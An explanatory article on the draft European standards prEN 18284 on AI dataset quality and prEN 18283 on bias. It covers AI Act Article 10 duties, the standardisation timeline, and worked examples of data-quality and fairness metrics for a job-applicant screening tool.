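# The draft European standards on AI datasets and bias: prEN 18284 and prEN 18283

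## What Article 10 requires and how the two draft standards fit in

prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 are two draft European standards for artificial intelligence. prEN 18284 concerns the quality and governance of datasets, and prEN 18283 concerns the management of bias. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing both at the European Commission's request, to support the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The prefix "prEN" marks a text that the two bodies have not yet adopted.

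The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices and places its strictest remaining requirements on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer, who uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties. Article 10 sets out the provider's duties on data in general terms. The two standards are supposed to turn these into requirements that an engineer can carry out and an inspector can check.

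### The duties in Article 10

Article 10(1) applies to high-risk AI systems that providers build by training models with data. It covers training data, from which the model learns; validation data, which developers use to tune the model and choose between versions; and testing data, which they hold back for a final check. All three must meet the criteria in the paragraphs of Article 10 that follow. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025), a set of slides by the convenor of the group that drafts both standards, reproduces most of the wording of those paragraphs.

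Paragraph 2 requires data governance and management practices "appropriate for the intended purpose" of the system, and it names eight matters that those practices must deal with. Suppose a company builds a tool that ranks job applicants and trains it on an employer's past hiring decisions. The company would have to attend to:

- (a) the relevant design choices, such as whether the tool predicts a recruiter's rating or how long a person stays in the job;
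- (b) how it collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection (people who sent in a CV did so to get a job, not to train a model);
- (c) preparation work such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation;
- (d) its assumptions about what the data measure and represent, for instance that past hiring decisions track ability;
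- (e) whether enough suitable data exist;
- (f) possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, especially where outputs shape later inputs, as when the tool's shortlists decide who gets hired and those hires become next year's training data;
- (g) measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it finds under (f);
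- (h) gaps or shortcomings in the data that stand in the way of compliance, and how to address them.

Points (f) and (g) set out the bias duty, where "bias" has a narrower meaning than it does in everyday or statistical use. Point (f) concerns the skews in a dataset that are likely to do harm, and many skews neither endanger nor discriminate against anyone.

Paragraph 3 sets requirements for the datasets themselves. Given the system's intended purpose, they must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and accurate as the provider can make them. They must also have the appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider may meet these criteria with one dataset or a combination of several, so if one employer's files contain too few older applicants, the company in the example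 could make up the shortage by adding files from another employer.

Paragraph 4 also requires datasets to reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, to the extent that its intended purpose requires. For example, job applications to banks in Madrid may be a poor basis for ranking nurses in Helsinki, even if the data are clean and complete.

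Paragraph 6 narrows all this for high-risk AI systems that involve no training on data, such as an expert system that infers a likely diagnosis from medical knowledge its developers have encoded. There the criteria apply only to the testing datasets. (Paragraph 5 was a provision of another kind, a conditional permission to process special categories of personal data for bias work, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now sets out in a new Article 4a.)

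None of these paragraphs contains a number or a method. They do not specify, for example, how many older applicants make a dataset "sufficiently" representative, or how large a gap between the selection rates of men and women should trigger a correction. A provider can decide these questions itself and defend its answers before an authority, but it will not know beforehand which answers the authority will accept.

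### What a provider gains by following a standard

Harmonised standards are meant to reduce this uncertainty. They are European standards that the standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a high-risk AI system that conforms to the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, under Article 40 of the Act. The Commission explains in its public answers on standards that this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to disprove conformity, whereas otherwise the provider would have to show it.

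Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may meet Article 10 by its own methods, but it must then show that they suffice. A standard protects the provider only for the requirements it covers. Annex Z of each standard maps its clauses to the provisions of the Act, and the provider must show by other means that it meets any requirement missing from that map.

A finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it. The Commission first checks that the published text is compatible with the Act and reflects the law accurately. A company that followed every clause of the draft prEN 18283 today might be well prepared, but it would have no presumption of conformity.

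### What the Commission ordered

In May 2023, before legislators had settled the Act, the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC standardisation request M/593, which listed ten subjects. The second was the "governance and quality of data sets used to build AI systems", as quoted in a project proposal by BSI, the British standards body. On this subject, the Commission asked for specifications on dataset quality and for data governance procedures, including ways to detect and address bias and the potential for proxy discrimination. A proxy is a variable that correlates with a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, without being one itself. For example, postcode can be a proxy for ethnic origin, so a model that uses postcodes may discriminate by ethnic origin even if it never receives that information.

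The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/613, brought the request for standards into line with the final Act. People in the field usually call it an amendment, but legally it repeals and replaces the 2023 decision. For datasets, it replaces the list of procedures with a single requirement that the standards "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 10". The standards still cannot ignore proxies, even though the new decision no longer uses the word "proxy", because the Commission stated that the technical content should stay the same and Article 10(2)(f) covers all discrimination that EU law prohibits. That includes indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage.

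M/613 also requires CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection, and to report on how they made the standards conform to EU law in both fields. Where applicable, the standards must contain "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for testing compliance. They must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. This definition matters for bias because many techniques for measuring and reducing it are recent, and their merits are contested.

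A harmonised standard may build on a text from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC only if that text is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. The standard may not contradict the Act's definitions. If it defines a term differently without contradicting the Act, Annex Z must state that the Act's definition prevails. Drafters also may not claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if the clause only refers to another standard that addresses it. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists published international documents on data quality (the ISO/IEC 5259 series) and on treating unwanted bias (ISO/IEC TS 12791). The European drafters can borrow from both, but they cannot claim to cover Article 10(3) by writing only "apply ISO/IEC 5259".

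### How the drafters divided the work

CEN and CENELEC work on AI through a joint technical committee, JTC 21, which they set up in 2021. Its Working Group 3, on engineering aspects, drafts both standards. The working drafts are confidential, and the bodies sell the enquiry drafts. This arrangement led the European Ombudsman to ask for more transparency in November 2026 (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The material anyone can read without paying or joining is mainly the official scopes and the chapter headings that Davenport showed in June 2025.

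DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the German standards body's project page for prEN 18284, describes a document with guidance and requirements for creating and managing datasets, and with metrics for "representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness". These are close to the four qualities in Article 10(3). According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prEN 18283 covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, which correspond most closely to Article 10(2)(f) and (g). Its scope is wider than that of Article 10, which is about data, because it includes bias that arises from the design of an algorithm. It also expressly includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want, judged by their own specification of the system, whereas Article 10(2)(f) concerns effects on people. The two tests can give different results, because a provider might accept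 a skew that the law forbids.

In the June 2025 outlines, the data draft covered raw data and annotations but referred the reader to the bias draft for removing bias from either. Under M/613, a standard that depends on another in this way must declare the dependence and may not claim the other's coverage as its own. If the final texts keep this structure, a provider who wants the presumption of conformity for all of paragraphs 2 to 4 will probably need both standards, and citation of only one would leave part of those paragraphs uncovered.

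Two related standards complement the drafts on datasets and bias. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to BSI, it requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix the levels. EN 18286, on quality management, covers the organisational system in which a provider runs its data and bias procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a broader suite of standards.

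### Deadlines, delays and a shortcut

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline set by M/593, and M/613 moved it to 31 August 2025, barely ten weeks after the Commission adopted the new request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that they missed that deadline too. The second deadline can hardly have been realistic for Article 10. Four days after the Commission's decision, Davenport was still appealing for more input on dataset governance, and the outline's heading on measures of bias carried the note "help welcomed".

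In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on what they called exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups made final comments. The boards also shortened the route to adoption. Normally a draft goes through a public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote, then revision, then a formal vote on the revised text. Now a draft that wins its enquiry vote can skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 will address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

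The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) points out that anyone in a member country may comment in the enquiry, even without belonging to a standards body. For many outsiders, this is the only chance to influence the text. Under the shortcut, if the vote goes well, a sound objection to, say, a bias measure may change nothing in the version that first gives providers a presumption of conformity.

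Working Group 3 went through both its drafts in a three-day workshop in Delft in early January 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the group was still adjusting them and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June, ahead of the public enquiry.

### EN 18286 as a precedent

The quality management standard, EN 18286, has already completed the whole process. The public enquiry on its draft, prEN 18286, ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ETUC reported that the draft failed both on the number of national members in favour and on the count weighted by population, and that it drew 1,288 comments. Without a positive vote, the draft could not take a shortcut to publication. The project editor prepared responses to the comments, and the committee scheduled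 a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss disputed points. The revised text then went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC had published EN 18286 by the end of July.

The Commission then cited the quality management standard in the Official Journal of 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* notes. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced it as the first harmonised standard for the Act. The process took eleven and a half months from the opening of the enquiry to citation, including a failed vote. A failed vote can therefore delay a standard without stopping it, and it helps critics because the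 drafters have to deal with the comments before publication.

### Where the two drafts stand

In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed both prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 as under development. DIN now offers an English edition of prEN 18283, the bias draft, dated November 2026. This suggests that the European enquiry has begun, but DIN gives no opening or closing date for it.

The dates of the risk management draft can be used to estimate when the enquiry on prEN 18283 opened. The Lithuanian Standards Board's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the risk management enquiry as running from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and the English edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated June 2026, the month after the enquiry opened. If prEN 18283 followed the same pattern, its enquiry would have opened in about October 2026 and would close around the end of the year. Germany may run on a later calendar.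 DIN's bilingual edition of the risk management draft, also titled *AI Risk Management* (2026), gives a German comment period of 11 September to 11 November, well after the Lithuanian one had ended.

The dataset standard, prEN 18284, has probably fallen behind prEN 18283. DIN listed no draft edition of prEN 18284 in August 2026, and no public date for its enquiry has appeared. The European Parliament briefing of October counted every standard except EN 18286 as still in development.

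The high-risk requirements, including Article 10, were originally due to apply to most systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them, partly because the standards were late, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems lawfully on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements until their design changes significantly.

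The dates are fixed even if the standards are not ready. At the pace of EN 18286, prEN 18283 would reach the Official Journal around autumn 2027, some weeks before the Annex III date. prEN 18284 would have to enter its enquiry by mid-December 2026 to arrive before that date too. A positive vote could shorten the process considerably. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will presumably have to extend or replace it if the drafts take nearly as long as EN 18286 did.

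## Planning, building and checking a dataset under prEN 18284

The most detailed public outline of prEN 18284 is a slide Davenport showed on 27 June 2025, which lists the main clause headings from a version dated two days earlier. The headings cover the stages of a dataset's life: governance and planning, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and retirement, and finally use in an AI system. This outline predates any enquiry draft, and no later contents page appears to be public. The structure may have changed since, because the drafts that CEN and CENELEC fast-tracked in October 2025 include datasets among their subjects, according to the law firm CMS.

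The headings give the order of the work but not the requirements under each one. A provider that wants to start now has to work out those requirements from Article 10 and published international standards, though the final text may differ from what it works out.

### What the ISO/IEC 5259 series offers

The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality is the obvious place to look for guidance. Part 1 provides the vocabulary, a data life cycle model and some usage scenarios, according to the catalogue entry for EN ISO/IEC 5259-1 (2025). Part 2 contains the measures. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but, according to its scope in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024), "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". Part 4 describes the process, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) mentions common approaches to labelling training data.

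All four parts of ISO/IEC 5259 quickly became European standards. In September 2024 ETUC reported a vote to adopt the series directly. The Lithuanian enquiry on Part 1 ran from 31 January to 3 April 2025 and drew no comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2025). CEN approved Part 2 "without any modification" on 18 May, according to EN ISO/IEC 5259-2, and the other three parts were valid in Estonia from 2 June, according to the Estonian standards body, EVS (2025). Work on prEN 18284 also began in September 2024, according to DIN, but that draft is still unfinished.

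The texts were adopted quickly because they were not changed, which is also why they do not satisfy Article 10 by themselves. They are European standards but not harmonised standards for the AI Act, so following them gives no presumption of conformity. The foreword of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the quality management draft, cites the Commission's request, and an annex links the draft's clauses to the Act. EN ISO/IEC 5259-2 mentions no request in its foreword and lists no such annex on its contents page.

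Part 2 is for organisations pursuing their own data quality objectives, so a company could set itself an undemanding target and meet it. Article 10, by contrast, ties the target to the system's intended purpose and the people it affects. Scores from Part 2 can still serve as evidence, but the provider has to show that they measure the right things and that the results are good enough.

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 has also published a guide to the many standards in this field, the technical report CEN/CLC/TR 18115, *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024). It maps the links between EU laws and international standards, and compares the quality characteristics in several of those standards. BSI's proposal for the report linked it to the dataset item in the Commission's request. Providers can use the report to find the relevant standards, but it sets no requirements to which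 a system could conform.

### Governance and planning

The outline begins with planning and its connection to the provider's quality management system. This step serves points (a), (d) and (e) of Article 10(2), on design choices, assumptions and the availability of suitable data. For example, a company building a tool to screen job applicants would have to decide what the tool predicts, for which jobs and in which countries, and then describe the applicants it expects.

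Suppose the company expects 20% of applicants to be over 50. Past applications may understate that share if the employer's advertisements put older people off, while national labour statistics include many people who would never apply. The plan should therefore record the figure, its source and date, and who approved it.

Planning also includes deciding how good the data must be. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, notes that quality above the target costs more, and advises building quality in at the design stage. For high-risk uses, it recommends particular care over provenance, representativeness, bias, personal data, auditability and the evaluation of outputs.

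Teams typically go wrong by starting with the data they already have and writing the purpose to fit. For example, an employer may use its past ten years of hiring decisions as the target because they are available, without recording or testing the assumption that those decisions track ability.

### Raw data

Raw data are the records before anyone labels them, such as the CVs and application forms. At this stage the provider chooses sources and decides how to clean and combine them, which Article 10(2)(b) and (c) cover. For each source, it should record who collected the data, when and for what original purpose, and log every record it removed or altered. Point (h), on gaps, also applies, so if one source has no applicants from a region where the tool will operate, the provider should note this in the log.

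Data collected for another purpose raise a legal question, whether the company may reuse them, and a technical one, whether they measure what the company needs. Personnel files, for example, show how the people an employer hired performed, but not how rejected applicants would have done. A tool trained on these files therefore learns only about people who had already been selected.

The outline also has a heading for poisoned data, records that someone has tampered with to corrupt the model, and refers the reader to cybersecurity for the details. Davenport noted that the drafters could not easily rely on the work of JTC 13, the European committee on cybersecurity, because the AI Act covers some systems that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not.

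### Annotations

An annotation is information that a person or program attaches to a raw record, such as the label "qualified" on a CV. The outline gives annotations their own clause, which makes sense because accurate CVs can have bad labels. Article 10(2)(c) covers annotation, and point (d) is also relevant because every label involves an assumption about what it represents.

The company has to choose who labels the CVs, what instructions they follow, how many people judge each CV and who settles disagreements. It should keep every version of the instructions, each person's judgements and the outcome of each dispute. If it stores only the final label, it cannot later tell which CVs the labellers disagreed on.

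Inconsistent labels are a common fault. *Data Quality Evaluation Tool*, a page from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists contradictory labels among the usual problems of image datasets, along with incomplete annotations and duplicates. When recruiters label CVs, one may treat a career break as disqualifying while another ignores it.

A simple agreement rate can make labels look more consistent than they are. Suppose two recruiters judge the same CVs, each marks 10% as qualified, and they agree on 85% of them. If each had picked 10% at random, they would still agree on about 82% (1% where both say yes and 81% where both say no). The company should compare agreement with this chance level. Even when agreement is high, the labels may be wrong because the recruiters share a prejudice. The outline leaves the correction of biased annotations to prEN 18283.

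### Measuring the four qualities

The published scope of prEN 18284 includes metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, but the draft's definitions and formulas are not public. The table gives a working definition of each quality, alongside the nearest ISO/IEC 5259-2 measures listed in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026). ISO/IEC 5259-2 covers 23 characteristics, but none is called "correctness", and the closest is "accuracy".

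| Quality | Working definition | Measures in ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Possible check on applicant data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | How well the data reflect the people and conditions for which the provider intends the system | Representativeness ratio | Share of people over 50 in the data, against their share of expected applicants |
| Relevance | How far the records and variables bear on the task | Feature relevance, record relevance | Share of records that concern the kinds of job the tool will screen for |
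| Completeness | Whether the values that should be there are there | Value, feature, record and label completeness, among others | Share of CVs with an employment history |
| Correctness | Whether the values are true | Syntactic and semantic accuracy, accuracy range, risk of inaccuracy | Share of employment dates that match the former employer's records |

Most of these measures are calculated by dividing the number of items that meet a requirement by the number to which it applies. If 8,700 of 10,000 CVs contain an employment history, that field is 87% complete. The hard part is deciding what counts as meeting the requirement. As Jung and colleagues complain, the definition of syntactic accuracy relies on a count of accurate values without explaining how to recognise them.

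They sort the measures by what is needed to calculate each one. Software can calculate most completeness measures from the data alone. Accuracy and relevance also need input such as a clean reference dataset or limits set by an expert. The representativeness ratio needs expert judgement, and they class it as a measure that nobody can yet automate. The tools therefore help least with representativeness, and the Act also does not specify how representative a dataset must be.

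Their experiments show that a single score can be misleading. In one, they corrupted half the cells in the affected columns of a hospital dataset. When they introduced typing errors, the score for syntactic accuracy fell by 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced values with other valid values from the same column, the score barely changed. Replacing a birth year of 1960 with 1990 would likewise have little effect on the score, although it makes the applicant 30 years younger. A language model that checked each value in the context of its record detected the replacements, but it took about 30 milliseconds per record, which makes it practical only for samples or small tables.

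In another experiment, they trained a model on synthetic patient records to predict falls. Every record had at least one blank, so the measure of complete records was zero before they added any errors. The model still ranked patients fairly well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A rule that rejected datasets with few complete records would have excluded this one. A threshold therefore makes sense only with a reason for using that measure for that task.

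The provider should therefore record more than the score. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) has a clause on reporting and an annex on documenting the measurement function. A useful entry would give the rule for counting an item, the reference data, the result, and the target the provider set beforehand.

Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reports that ETSI, another European standards body, has published its own 18 data quality metrics, and that tests on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias. But the Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC, so ETSI's list is no substitute for prEN 18284.

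### Release, maintenance and retirement

At release, the provider fixes a version of the dataset and approves it for use. This is a good time to confirm that the data have the qualities Article 10(3) requires and to list the remaining gaps under Article 10(2)(h). The provider has to decide whether the data are good enough, and for which uses. A release note would state the version, contents, quality scores, known gaps and permitted uses. The outline borrows wording from ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard on describing AI systems transparently. Without fixed versions, a team may train on a shared folder that changes every week, and nobody can later establish which records were used to train the model.

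Datasets also go out of date. Job titles change, and an employer that recruited only in Madrid may open an office in Helsinki, which changes the setting that the data must reflect under Article 10(4). Article 10(2)(c) includes "updating" among the operations it covers. The provider needs to decide in advance what will trigger a review, such as a set date, a new market or a shift in the applicants, and to log each change to the dataset and the reason for it.

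Retiring a dataset calls for a record of which models used it and what happened to each copy. A typical failure is to delete an applicant's CV from the current version but leave it in older ones.

### Use, and keeping test data independent

The last clause in the outline covers the use of datasets in AI, "especially semantic independence of testing data". Article 10 requires testing data of adequate quality, and a test is of little use if the model was trained on the answers. The provider must choose how to divide its records among training, validation and testing. It should keep the rule it used, a list of the records in each set, and a log of who has had access to the test set.

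The outline does not define "semantic independence", but the word "semantic" suggests that it requires more than the absence of identical files. For example, one person may apply for three jobs with three differently worded CVs. If two of the CVs are used for training and the third for testing, the tool may do well on the third because its training data included the same applicant. Keeping all of a person's applications in the same set prevents this.

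*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) recommended avoiding redundancy between validation and test datasets, and ISO/IEC 5259-2 includes a measure of sample independency. DIN SPEC 92007, a free specification dated June 2026, sets out general requirements for test datasets.

### A worked example: applicants over 50

Suppose the company has 10,000 training records, of which 800 (8%) come from people over 50, but it expects 20% of applicants to be over 50. If it adds x records, all from people over 50, their share becomes (800 + x) / (10,000 + x), which equals 20% when x is 1,500. Adding 1,200 records, the difference between 800 and 20% of the original 10,000, would be too few because each added record also increases the total.

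The company could reach 20% more cheaply by discarding 6,000 records from younger applicants, which would waste information, or by copying older applicants' records until it has 2,300, which would add no information. The share would be the same in each case, so a ratio of shares does not show whether the 2,300 records come from 2,300 older people or from 800 people whose records were copied. New records also need checking. If all 1,500 came from one hospital, they would correct the age balance but distort the mix of occupations.

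Testing raises a separate problem. Take a test set of 600 applicants in which exactly 20%, or 120 people, are over 50. If one in five of them is qualified, the company has 24 people with whom to estimate the tool's true-positive rate for older applicants, which is the share of qualified applicants that it correctly lets through. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

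where p is the measured rate and n is the number of qualified applicants in the group. With a measured rate of about 60% and 24 people, the margin is about 20 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be 40%, which would mean that the tool rejects most qualified older applicants, or 80%. With 60 people the margin shrinks to about 12 points. A comparison with younger applicants is less certain still, because their rate has a margin of its own.

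To find 60 qualified older applicants at the same proportions, the company would need a test set of 1,500. It could instead add 180 older applicants to the original 600. Older applicants would then make up 38% of the test set, so the company would have to report each age group separately or weight the results before calculating an overall rate. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 qualified older applicants.

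A dataset that matches population shares can therefore still have too little data to test a small group, because the margin of error depends on how many people from the group are in the dataset, not on their share of it. The company should choose an acceptable margin at the planning stage, while it can still collect more records and before the results can influence its choice.

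## Finding, measuring and reducing bias under prEN 18283

A tool can reject good older applicants even when the dataset used to build it includes enough older applicants and their records are accurate. prEN 18283 is meant to address this kind of fault. According to DIN, its scope covers any data used to build or assess a system, so it applies to skewed test sets as well as skewed training sets.

The scope also includes bias from the design of the algorithm. Suppose the company trains its job-applicant tool to make as few mistakes as possible overall, and four in five applicants are younger. Training then reduces the total most by judging younger applicants correctly, so the model may rely on signs of ability that suit them, such as recent courses. This bias can arise even if all the records are true, because it comes from the choice of objective.

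Davenport's June 2025 slides also outline this draft. Its clauses cover, in order, how bias shows itself, management requirements, assessment and measures, methods for reducing bias, and methods for reducing its impact. The slide lists subclauses on raw data and annotations but none on algorithms, though it skips some clause numbers and so may be incomplete. No contents page or preview of the November 2026 edition appears to be public, so it is unclear what has changed. The scope seems stable, since ETUC's February 2026 summary closely matches DIN's.

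### Two ISO/IEC documents to work from

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report known as TR 24027, defines terms, lists sources of bias and describes fairness measures. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), a technical specification known as TS 12791, builds on that report and covers how to treat unwanted bias at every stage, from planning a system to disposing of it. It applies only to classification, in which a system sorts cases into categories, and regression, in which it predicts a number.

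CEN and CENELEC (CEN/CLC) have adopted both documents, but neither is binding or a harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN/CLC (2023) is the European version of the report. The European version of the specification, CEN/CLC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), is provisional and initially valid for three years. CEN approved it in October 2024 and planned to ask its members after two years whether to convert it into a European Standard. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies in the Act, stresses that the adopted text is a technical specification and not a standard.

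### How bias shows itself

ISO/IEC TR 24027 defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. Much such bias is useful. For example, a tool for hiring nurses should favour people with a nursing licence. The technical report calls bias unwanted when it is not intended as part of the system's objectives, and uses "unfair" only for results.

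Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 types of bias in the report, which groups their sources into human thinking, data and engineering decisions. Any of these can produce the same symptom. If the tool rejects too many qualified older applicants, the recruiters who labelled the CVs may have marked people down for career breaks, the data may include few older nurses, or an engineer may have chosen "years since last qualification" as an input. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a company that has measured a gap still has to find its cause.

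### Managing and assessing bias

The outline's clause on management connects bias to risk management and the quality management system. ISO/IEC TS 12791 gives an idea of what such a clause might require. Under it, the organisation must consider groups at risk even when the data do not identify their members, and a note adds that these groups can be intersectional, such as older women. TS 12791 sets no numerical tolerances, so the organisation must choose its own before it evaluates the system, justify them, and put any criteria for outputs in numbers. Our company might decide in advance that the share of qualified applicants the tool misses may be at most five percentage points higher among older applicants than among younger ones.

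The specification also requires the organisation to declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied with the system. The clause specifies no consequence if they are dissatisfied.

For assessment, ISO/IEC's final draft of TS 12791, from June 2024, has the most detail, and the published version keeps its clause headings. It begins with static testing, which means examining the data without running anything. One check is whether missing content is spread evenly across groups. If 5% of younger people's CVs lack employment dates but 20% of older people's do, the tool knows less about older applicants. Where the data allow it, the organisation must attach group membership to each record for testing, even if the model never receives it. The draft's example is a credit-rating system that excludes gender from training but keeps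 it as metadata. (Whether data protection law permits this for sensitive traits is a separate question.)

Dynamic testing follows, first of the model and then of the whole system, because a product can be unfair even if its model is fair. If the recruiter's screen shows only the top 20 names, a small difference in scores can mean that the recruiter never sees some candidates. The draft also requires tests with extreme inputs for each group at risk, which for this tool might include a 64-year-old whose forty years of jobs don't fit on the form.

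Despite this list of tests, TS 12791 says in its clause on data sources that "quantitative assessment of unwanted bias is not usually tractable", and it recommends documenting sources so that the organisation knows where measurement is most worthwhile. This position fits poorly with the Commission's demand for objectively verifiable criteria.

### Four rates

Most fairness measures for a yes-or-no decision start from four counts within each group. True positives (TP) are qualified applicants whom the tool selects, and false negatives (FN) are qualified applicants whom it rejects. False positives (FP) are unqualified applicants whom it selects, and true negatives (TN) are unqualified applicants whom it rejects. From these come:

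- selection rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- true-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The company now tests its tool on 1,000 new applicants. Of the 800 younger applicants, 400 are qualified, and the tool selects 320 of these along with 80 unqualified people. Of the 200 older applicants, 60 are qualified, which is a larger share than the one in five the company assumed when planning. The tool selects 36 of these along with 14 unqualified people.

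The selection rate is therefore 50% for younger applicants and 25% for older ones. The true-positive rates are 80% and 60%, so a qualified older applicant is twice as likely to be rejected as a qualified younger one. With these sample sizes, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The tool is right about 640 of the 800 younger applicants (80%) and 162 of the 200 older ones (81%). The older group's figure is high because many of its applicants are unqualified and the tool correctly rejects most of them. TS 12791 tells organisations to compare "functional correctness" between groups and to document their choice of metric. A company that chose overall accuracy could report that its tool works slightly better for older people.

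### Why the measures conflict

ISO/IEC TR 24027 has headings for four fairness measures. As usually defined, demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups, equality of opportunity means equal true-positive rates, predictive equality means equal false-positive rates, and equalized odds means equal true-positive and false-positive rates. The report has no separate heading for equal precision, but it has a clause on other metrics.

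To achieve equalized odds, the company would have to select 48 of the 60 qualified older applicants (80%) and 28 of the 140 unqualified ones (20%). The table compares this result with two alternatives that also keep the true-positive rate at 80%.

| | Younger | Older, as tested | Older, equal error rates | Older, equal selection rate | Older, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 320 | 36 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
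| Unqualified people selected | 80 | 14 | 28 | 52 | 12 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% | 38% | 50% | 30% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 10% | 20% | 37% | 9% |
| Precision | 80% | 72% | 63% | 48% | 80% |

With equal error rates, older applicants still have a selection rate of only 38%, and their precision falls to 63%, against 80% for younger applicants. These figures are illustrative and are not thresholds from prEN 18283. Under any standard, equalising error rates does not necessarily equalise selection rates or precision.

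The cause is the base rate, the share of each group that is qualified, which is 50% for younger applicants and 30% for older ones. If b is the base rate, then

selection rate = b × true-positive rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate.

This gives a selection rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% for younger applicants and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% for older ones. When both groups have the same error rates, the gap in selection rates equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, here 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

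Precision behaves in a similar way. The number of qualified people selected for each unqualified one is

(true-positive rate / false-positive rate) × b / (1 − b),

which comes to 4 for younger applicants and about 1.7 for older ones. With equal error rates and unequal base rates, precision can match only if the tool selects no unqualified people at all (or no qualified ones). A less than perfect tool cannot satisfy every measure at once, however well its engineers do their work.

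So the company has to choose based on which mistakes matter most. A qualified applicant cares about the true-positive rate. A manager who interviews the shortlist cares about precision, and if the older candidates on it are less often suitable, managers may start to discount them. Selection rates are usually criticised for ignoring qualifications, but they also do not depend on the labels, which is an advantage when the labels are suspect. If recruiters had wrongly marked 40 of the older applicants as unqualified, the true base rate would be 50% in both groups and the conflict would disappear, but every measure calculated from the labels would still show it.

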